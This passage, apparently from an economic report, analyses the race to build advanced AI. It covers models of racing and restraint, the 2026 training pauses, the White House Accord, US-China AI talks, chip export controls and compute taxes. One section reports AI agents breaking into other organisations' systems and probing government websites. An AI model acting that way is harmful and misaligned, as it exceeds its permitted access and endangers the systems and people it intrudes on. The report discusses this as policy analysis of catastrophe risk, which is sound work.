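The next few years may narrow the range. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter says the companies are catching up with a jump in productivity that has already happened. She accepts that they may be over-investing, but warns that companies can also invest too little. If they are only catching up, spending should level off once they have enough equipment. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend $1,163bn in 2027, with free cash flow of about minus $163bn, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*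 (2026). If spending kept climbing after that while growth in cloud profits slowed, demand would look like a much weaker explanation.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would show how companies change their plans when something unexpected happens to a rival. For example, researchers could compare how Oracle's competitors and non-competitors changed their chip orders and building plans after the delay to Oracle's Wisconsin data centre. They would need dated internal budgets, because published guidance comes only every few months and combines many projects.

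Even this test has a complication, because a delay at Oracle may send its customers to Amazon or Microsoft, which would then build more data centres just to serve them. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying delays at sites that developers use only for training. Such a delay turns away no customers in the short run, so a rival that changed its own training plans would probably be reacting to its position in the race or to what it had learned about the other developer.

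Chip orders with prices and delivery dates would show how much of each budget increase bought more computing. Records of how many chips were serving customers, training models or standing idle would help explain the rentals. For instance, they could show whether the chips xAI rented to Anthropic had been idle, or whether xAI had to give up some of its own research to free them.

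## Whether competing developers would slow down together

In the contests described so far, the losers lose only money. Advanced AI may add a shared hazard, where one developer's speed creates a risk of disaster for all developers and the public. This could make a race worse, because each developer counts only its own part of the loss. It could also make rivals more cautious, because a disaster would end the winner's profits too. Researchers have built several economic models to work out which effect is stronger.

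### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team whose skill minus care is highest wins, and its level of care is the chance that its AI turns out safe.

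Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader's is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.7, its rival can choose 0.4 and win. The leader is sure of winning only if it cuts its care level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the follower values the leader's safe success half as much as its own, it has less reason to take risks, so the leader can double its care level to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The danger is therefore greatest when the teams are enemies and close in skill.

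In a model of an AI race, Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can raise the danger, as can telling teams more about each other's abilities. A team that knows its lead is small must cut corners to stay ahead. But each team in the model chooses only once, so none can respond when a rival becomes more careful.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

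A simplified example shows why. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its budget it spends on safety. A firm that spends a fraction a of its budget on speed, while its rivals' fractions add up to A, then has this chance of winning safely:

a/(a + A) × (1 − a)

With n equal firms, each does best by choosing

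a = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

Each firm puts 33% of its budget into speed when there are two firms, 40% when there are three, and 47% when there are ten. A firm with more rivals has more to gain from speed because it starts with a lower chance of winning. Against one equal rival, it already wins half the time and can gain only the other half, while against nine it wins a tenth of the time and can gain the other nine tenths.

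Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, her university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that wins the race, a disaster costs every firm 10, and a disaster is 60% likely whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and losing to a rival has an expected value of −6. A firm with an even chance of winning can expect −4 if it races, so it stays in because dropping out and letting a rival win would leave it with −6. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would get zero. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a similar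 trap for the United States and China, where rivals may deploy AI early even though the risk gives it a negative expected value.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. If there are few, they spend some of the extra money on safety and the risk falls, but above the critical number the risk rises. More chips could therefore make a race between two developers safer but a race between ten more dangerous.

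### Keeping pace with safety research

Firms in *Racing to the Precipice* make one decision, but real companies can change course every few months. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any moment. The safe level of capability rises at its own steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below that level. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

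A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, while the safety threshold for capability rises at half of full speed. Both firms start at the threshold and discount future profit by 15% a year. If both race, profit grows by 10% a year, but a disaster may end it. If both keep pace with the threshold, profit grows by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. The table gives the value of each course as a multiple of current yearly profit, for three rates of disaster.

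| Rate of disaster while racing, per year | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace | What firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Race |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Keep pace |

If λ is the rate of disaster, g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and β the effect of its rival's, keeping pace together is at least as good as racing when

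λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and racing remains an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone, when

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

In the example, these boundaries are 5% and 15% a year. Between these two rates, both firms would prefer to keep pace, but they may still race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If two level firms are racing and one slows down, the other becomes the leader and the danger stays the same, so the slower firm loses profit without becoming any safer.

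When the risk is above 15%, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. The leader gives up 15 percentage points of growth a year, but it avoids the larger risk until the rival catches up. Racing forever is then no longer an equilibrium.

In the low-risk case, a 3% yearly chance of disaster becomes a 26% chance over ten years, and both firms still prefer to race. They count only their own lost profits, so the public could want them to slow down long before the firms wanted to.

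Faster safety progress and more patient owners make restraint easier to sustain. But if safety research has fallen too far behind, the leading developer may race forever, because during a long wait it would give up too much growth and remain exposed to danger.

#### Hidden progress

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so rivals may not see right away that a firm has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before rivals can see a new model and before it brings profit or danger. In the example, a firm that secretly races for a year can build a lead worth half a year of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

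With the same figures, the formula implies that firms can sustain restraint at a 6% yearly rate of disaster only if the delay is no longer than about a year. At 10%, they can tolerate a delay of almost six years. Below 5%, openness does not help, because both firms would rather race.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

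In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why the agreement is so hard. In their model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart. The model assumes that only new development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning money from existing AI without risk.

If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, they will continue development only up to a point. When the firms are equally advanced, each wants to continue only while the growth in its profit from further development exceeds the rate of disaster. Once the rate of disaster catches up with that growth, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will stop immediately too, so either can end the race by stopping first.

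Firms that see each other clearly don't race forever, but the limit on how far they go can still be very dangerous. In one example, each firm's potential market grows by 30% per period of development, and the rate of disaster starts at 20% per period and keeps rising. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop after one period, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If a more advanced firm wins a larger share, the furthest any firm develops is between 1.9 and 3.5 periods, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%.

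When news of a stop arrives late, racing forever can become an equilibrium, even if both firms would have stopped immediately with perfect information. A firm that stops falls further behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. In another example, this happens if the news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, which is a long delay given that a single period of racing brings a 63% chance of disaster. If the news arrives faster, the firms do eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while.

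#### Trusting that a rival will stop

A firm may also worry that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. The next table continues the second example, with news taking two periods on average to arrive.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 9–17% | Willing firms may stop together or may race |
| Above 17% | Some firm usually stops |

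If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to slow down, the chance that two willing firms race forever is below 5%. These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme. If the danger were smaller, continuing would be less harmful and stopping first would be harder to justify.

When trust is low, faster news of a rival's stop can make cooperation harder. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes longer than 2.3 periods to arrive, firms can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to check on the rival would be too risky. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 periods, cooperation is possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a prompt response.

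Even when rivals agree to stop, one of them may secretly carry on, as usually happened in the role-playing games described earlier.

### Eighteen months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how the timing of AI progress differs between racing and restraint. He models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory has its own chips and chooses a fixed share of them for research on more capable models. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

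When the laboratories race, they put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a limit that binds every laboratory, they put in only 0.06% and take 69 months.

#### Why halving research saves only four months

A laboratory that cuts its research doesn't slow down in proportion. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used, so four times the chips give twice the speed. Research speed at a given level of capability therefore doubles every 12 months if the laboratory keeps the same share. With these assumptions, his formula for the length of the takeoff period, T, becomes

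2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where x is the percentage of compute spent on capability research. If x is 50, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. If the laboratory halves its share to 25%, the right side becomes

1 + √2 × 1.83 = 3.59

and T is 12 × log₂ 3.59, or 22.1 months. Half of the research effort is gone, but the laboratory finishes only 4.1 months later.

If research speed were proportional to compute and the number of chips stayed fixed, halving a laboratory's research share would double the takeoff period to 36 months. Diminishing returns alone reduce this to 25.5 months, because the chips the laboratory gives up are the least productive ones. Growth in compute reduces it further, to 22.1 months, because a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with more chips. Rapid data centre construction therefore cancels part of any slowdown. A laboratory would have to cut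 its research share to about 3.4%, roughly a fifteenth of its starting level, to extend the takeoff period to 36 months.

#### Why the laboratories race

Slowing down is worthwhile in the model mainly because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. A racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while under a common rule a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

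The difference has two causes. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its research creates, which raises the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 points. Competition for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 points, because a laboratory that delays alone for a month lowers its chance of winning, while a joint delay leaves every laboratory's chance unchanged.

The contest looks so important partly because Gan fitted its strength to produce the racing speed he had already assumed. He took the 18 months as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories use half of their compute for research. He then set the value of a head start so that they would want to use that much. This meant that a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals would win 55%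 of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. Nobody has measured whether a head start matters this much.

The results in the table also depend on the danger figures put into the model. The AI Futures Project's example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff, and a 40% chance if regulators limit the risk each company may take. Gan used both figures to set the model's hazard and the value of safety research.

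| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The best research share under the rule rises to 0.72%, which by his formula means a takeoff of about 48 months. The contest also matters less, since removing it would close 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% when the starting chance is 75%. If the laboratories already counted all of the danger their research creates, removing the contest would close 20% of the gap, compared with 39%.

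Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though the surveys don't assume such a fast takeoff. If the chance were below about 12%, the laboratories would spend more than half of their compute on research even without a race, because they would want the profits sooner.

The 69-month figure also depends on Gan's assumption that owners are patient, discounting future profit by only 3% a year. The Wachters assumed that owners of AI companies require a 15% return. At that rate, the best common rule would last between 37 and 55 months. The best rule here is the one that maximises the three laboratories' combined profits. The model leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

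### One laboratory's restraint

One laboratory achieves much less by slowing down alone than all three would by slowing down together. If it cuts its research to 0.06% in Gan's baseline, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. By his formula, the rivals would then finish in about 20 months, only two months later than before. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction the laboratories would get if all three made the same cut.

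The rivals do at least slow down, which agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about credible commitments. But Gan shows that a small step by one laboratory could make the others speed up. When one laboratory holds back, the others become more likely to win. If the prize is most of what they could gain, they have less reason to push for better odds and can slow down. If it is small compared with what they would earn anyway, their improved chances give them more reason to speed up. With three laboratories, the response changes direction when the prize is three times the value each keeps whether it wins or loses. Gan's baseline uses exactly this ratio, so a very small cut by one laboratory would leave the others' plans unchanged.

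A common rule would need enforcement, because once all three laboratories had slowed down, each could improve its chances by secretly speeding up. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

Developers could slow the race without reducing the number of data centres. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever developers do, so under the common rule almost 95% of their chips would serve customers. Whether developers would keep buying chips at that rate depends on how much of the demand comes from customers rather than research. If they bought fewer, their research would slow further.

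### Would fewer competitors be safer?

In the models, more competitors generally bring more danger, but the models differ on whether each competitor also goes faster. In Gan's model, two laboratories spend 11% of their compute on capability research, take about 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three laboratories spend 50%. Four or five spend 95%, which is everything except the 5% reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81%.

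These results assume that adding a laboratory doesn't in itself make development more dangerous. Gan divides a fixed total danger among the laboratories, so each ignores a larger share of it as their number grows. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more join, because its chance of winning falls. The total danger still rises for up to five laboratories, since there are more places where something can go wrong.

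The answer also depends on how new firms get their resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms share a fixed total, so each new firm leaves the others with less. Gan assumes that every new laboratory gets its own full supply of chips. The first assumption is more realistic while chips are scarce, and the second once manufacturers can expand production.

Having only one developer would not ensure safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist also keeps going until the danger outweighs its own profit, and it has no reason to consider the public's losses.

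### Would more openness help?

Studies disagree more sharply about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms can restrain each other more easily when they see each other's progress. The main difference is whether firms can respond to what they learn. If they choose only once, learning that a rival is close behind only gives them a reason to cut corners. If they can change course, each can slow down while its rival does and speed up if the rival cheats.

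In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about building more capable AI, rather than only revealing its progress, all of them would advance together. None could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each laboratory would also have to take the whole danger into account, because its research would advance the others and add to the danger from all of them. The laboratories would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even without one.

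Companies that publish some of their models fall far short of this, because they usually publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and keep other research private. Gan leaves out the help their findings give foreign competitors. The catastrophe he models is a loss of control over AI, so he doesn't include criminals or armies that might misuse what the laboratories publish.

### What the extra time is for

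All these arguments for slowing down together depend on safety improving while developers wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safe level of capability keeps rising during a pause, so the danger eventually passes. In Gan's model, a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If researchers learned nothing in that time, slowing down would only prolong the period of dangerous AI, and neither the racing laboratories nor anyone setting a common rule for them would choose it.

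In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when development does, so safety research isn't needed. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what would happen if existing AI stayed dangerous after development stopped. Suppose further development would raise a firm's profit by 10% a year, and the rate of disaster is 20%. The firm would stop if that ended the danger, but it would carry on if the danger stayed at 20% either way, because stopping would gain it nothing. When the danger persists, companies would slow down only if further development made it grow fast enough, and those that already expected a disaster would have the least to lose by continuing.

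In Gan's model, laboratories respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But because research is now safer, the laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance of catastrophe back up to 66% and reverses about a quarter of the improvement.

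## What agreements and controls could change

Stopping a training run does not stop construction of the developer's next data centre. Anyone who wants to slow or redirect AI must therefore decide whether to limit how much computing capacity companies build, limit how fast their models improve, or set rules for using the models safely. A limit on building would leave customers with fewer or more expensive services. A limit on research would make them wait longer for better models, but it would free chips to run the existing ones. Safety rules need not reduce services, raise their prices or delay better models, although they take money and staff time from other work.

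### Pausing training while building continues

A pause in training gains less time than its length suggests if the number of chips keeps growing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, growth in compute doubles research speed every 12 months, so a laboratory that pauses for a year restarts at twice the speed. Without the pause, it would have finished the takeoff period in 18 months. After the pause it needs T months, where

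2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

This gives T = 11.2. Counting the pause, the laboratory finishes after about 23 months, so the 12-month pause delays it by only five months. The table applies the same formula to other pauses. Whenever the laboratories are training, they use half of their chips for research.

| What stops | Months to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Training, for the first year | 23 |
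| Training and growth in compute, for the first year | 30 |
| Growth in compute throughout, while training continues | 32 |

On these assumptions, freezing the number of chips causes a longer delay than pausing training for a year. The gap would shrink if compute grew more slowly, or if research depended more on people than on chips. A training pause also gives safety researchers the full year to work before anyone trains a stronger model, a benefit the table leaves out.

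### What developers did by themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks online with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites, and would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

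Each company bound only itself and decided for itself when it had done enough. The pauses are some evidence that a developer will stop when its own models misbehave, even with rivals close behind. But by the formula above, a laboratory that stopped all its research for two weeks would finish only about five days later. Building also continued. In the third quarter, which included OpenAI's August pause, the four largest hyperscalers spent 84% more on capital investment than a year earlier. They had placed many of the orders behind this spending long before, so a short pause could hardly have changed the figure.

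Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow the development of new models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed the call for pacing, while President Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

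The evaluators could still help with a later agreement. A developer is more likely to hold back if it can see that its rivals are doing the same, and evaluators who work inside a company see more than those who test a finished model. But evaluators can only report that a company is speeding up, so someone else has to have the power to stop it.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to compete less. In the earlier contest for a fixed prize of $900bn, three companies that agreed to halve their spending would double their expected profit to $200bn each, even if the agreement made no one safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests treating limits on research and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. American competition authorities already weigh the benefits of some joint research and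 standard-setting against the harm. A limit on research that left companies free to compete for customers would be easier to defend than a limit on building data centres.

### The White House Accord

Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Only two of the five hyperscalers signed, Alphabet (through Google) and Meta, and they account for 42% of the five companies' forecast capital spending in 2026.

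The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from accidentally hacking into systems. At each company, an internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. Both will report to an independent committee of the board.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor. The companies also did not agree on any penalties, and they don't have to publish what the auditors find. An auditor who depends on a company for future work may hesitate to criticise it, and outsiders may never learn the result.

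The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. The companies also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

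More safety work would probably reduce the danger, but the accord leaves companies free to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates that if every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset some of the benefit by moving more chips from serving customers to capability research. If they also agreed to a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%. The starting figure of 75% is an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the exact numbers.

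When Trump announced the accord, he repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to Hindustan Times. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. It also describes a June order that set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. American policy therefore aims to make models safer without slowing research or construction.

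The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law. A law could bind Microsoft, Amazon and future competitors as well as the six signatories, and it could require auditors to publish their findings. But compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety team and an audit cost $30m a year, that would be 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $10bn and 30% for one with $100m. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering only developers that use very large amounts of compute.

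### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington later that month to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

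Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. A quick, credible explanation could prevent the defensive escalation that the security dilemma describes.

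Before the planned US-China AI incident channel could work, both countries would need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests including an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A stolen model or an AI-driven market crash would be harder to classify. Reporting an incident may also reveal a weakness, so Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

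Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, which says only that AI should remain under human control. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that, when asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

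So far, the US and Chinese governments have mainly promised to talk. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither government therefore has much reason to accept a limit that would leave it behind the other. McGuire still expects the dialogue to build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

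### Could anyone check a limit on compute?

A treaty on AI would need a way to catch cheating, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, an outside group, has located nearly half of the world's AI compute. Governments could find more, since they have their own satellites and can demand sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of chips, which would let inspectors compare the chips a country has bought with those they can find.

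It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. The same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Inspectors could look at computing records, or check a random selection of chips. If a company were secretly using 5% of its chips for training, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

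If it were using only 0.06%, inspectors would need about 5,000 checks for the same chance.

Small violations of a limit on research chips can matter because the first few chips a laboratory puts into research are the most productive. In a data centre with 100,000 equal chips, the best common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* would allow 60 for capability research. If every laboratory used 600, the takeoff period would shrink from 69 months to about 50. A looser limit would be easier to check but would achieve less.

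Capacity is the easiest thing to verify, even for someone who mainly cares about speed. But limits on capacity are blunter, since they hold back hospitals and software companies that want to use AI as well as the laboratories that want to develop it. With inspections, a company might lose trade secrets to inspectors, and a government would have to let foreigners look inside data centres that its army or intelligence agencies also use.

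### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms because few companies can make chips. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, relies on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. A rule that binds one of these companies affects every customer further down the supply chain.

The United States has used this power mainly to limit China's computing capacity. It restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. China still makes far fewer AI chips than the United States, but part of that gap predates the controls.

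Export controls probably do less to reduce the world's total AI compute. During a shortage, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to a buyer elsewhere. The controls could lower total production later if losing Chinese customers discouraged manufacturers from building factories.

Bornstein and Bedi credit the controls with pushing Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently, and describe two of DeepSeek's methods. One divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each token. The other compresses information the model must keep in memory while it writes. Developers elsewhere can copy both methods, so controls meant to slow China may have helped other countries get more from their chips.

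#### Helping a rival's chip industry

A ban on foreign chips also gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market. Suppose a Chinese chip costs twice as much as a foreign one for the same computing power, and each doubling of total production lowers its cost by 20%. Given the choice, Chinese customers would buy the foreign chip, and the domestic manufacturer would gain little experience. If they had to buy the domestic chip, its cost would halve after about three doublings of production, matching the foreign chip's cost if the foreign chip had not improved.

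But foreign chips keep improving, and experience is less useful to a manufacturer that cannot buy the right machines. Controls on chipmaking equipment may therefore preserve a lead for longer than controls on chips alone. China's low chip output so far suggests a protected market has not been enough, though a few years is a short time to build such an industry.

#### Smuggling and retaliation

Advanced chips are small and valuable, which makes them worth smuggling. The Straits Times reported in November that Nvidia was facing scrutiny over alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips. Companies may also be able to rent chips in another country, unless the rules cover rentals as well as sales. A register of chips would help curb smuggling, but officials would have to check that the chips stayed where their owners said they were.

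The United States announced new interim rules on advanced chips days before the Shenzhen summit, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. The Straits Times reports that China threatened countermeasures. China had already suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. China could therefore respond to chip controls by restricting materials that other industries need.

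The timing also shows how two policies can conflict. The dialogue is supposed to reassure China, while the new rules give it another reason to want its own chips. American officials may think that limiting a rival's compute justifies the extra suspicion, but they cannot count the rules as a step towards a joint slowdown.

### Electricity and land

Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. A state may want such a pause for reasons unrelated to an AI race, since people in many American communities worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills. A pause can reduce the capacity that opens later, but only if companies can't find another way to build it, and it doesn't switch off sites that already have power.

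Companies can get around a pause on grid connections by generating power on site, as Stargate's builders in Abilene quickly got a permit to do. If gas turbines are available, a pause may lead companies to burn more gas and still build almost as much data centre capacity.

A company can also move its project elsewhere. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a year's delay costs a data centre's owner more than a doubling of the electricity price, so a company facing a year's wait in Texas has good reason to build somewhere more expensive if it can open there on time. A company that has already bought land and obtained its other permits may prefer to wait out a short pause, because starting again elsewhere could take longer.

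It is too early to tell from finished data centres whether building moved. American projects take about two years from approval to first operation, so a replacement site approved in autumn 2026 would open in late 2028. Land purchases and requests for power in other states would give an earlier sign. But credit tightened in the same months, so a project that disappeared from Texas may have lost its lenders rather than moved to another state. Researchers could compare companies that need to borrow with those that can pay from their own cash. If cash-rich companies also stopped applying in Texas and applied elsewhere, the pause would be the more likely cause.

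Raising the price of electricity may do less than limiting how much companies can have. In *Power Couple?*, the cost of power holds a developer back only if the energy needed for better AI grows faster than the value of that AI. If value keeps pace, the developer keeps expanding even when the extra power comes from fossil fuels, and new wind or solar farms can support more AI without replacing those fuels. The paper suggests that value may currently be keeping pace for the most advanced models.

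A state that limits data centres loses some construction work and tax revenue, while customers elsewhere may hardly notice. Local limits are a reasonable way to protect a local grid but a weak way to slow AI, because chip owners can look for sites elsewhere. If Texas imposed limits, for example, the owners of chips meant for data centres there would look for another place to install them.

### Putting a price on compute

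A government could also let companies build but make them pay for the harm they cause. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it would pay about $46m a year. Over 12 years, discounted at 6% a year, the tax comes to roughly $380m. That is less than 4% of the roughly $10bn that such a site in the United States is worth to its owner.

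A tax of this size would stop few profitable projects, although it might affect which of two countries a company builds in. Bornstein and Bedi also object that it charges data centres that run on clean energy as much as those that run on coal. A larger tax would slow construction more, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to leave.

#### How cap-and-trade would work

Under cap-and-trade, a regulator sets an overall limit and issues permits that add up to it. Companies can trade the permits but face heavy penalties if they exceed the amount their permits allow. Several governments already use this system for carbon emissions, and Bornstein and Bedi propose applying it to AI.

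Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, and the regulator gives each 90 permits. Company A can save a unit for $1m by improving its software. Company B's software is already efficient, so saving a unit costs it $3m.

| | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Permits received | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cost if they cannot trade | $10m | $30m | $40m |
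| Compute used if they trade | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Cost if permits trade at $2m | $0 | $20m | $20m |

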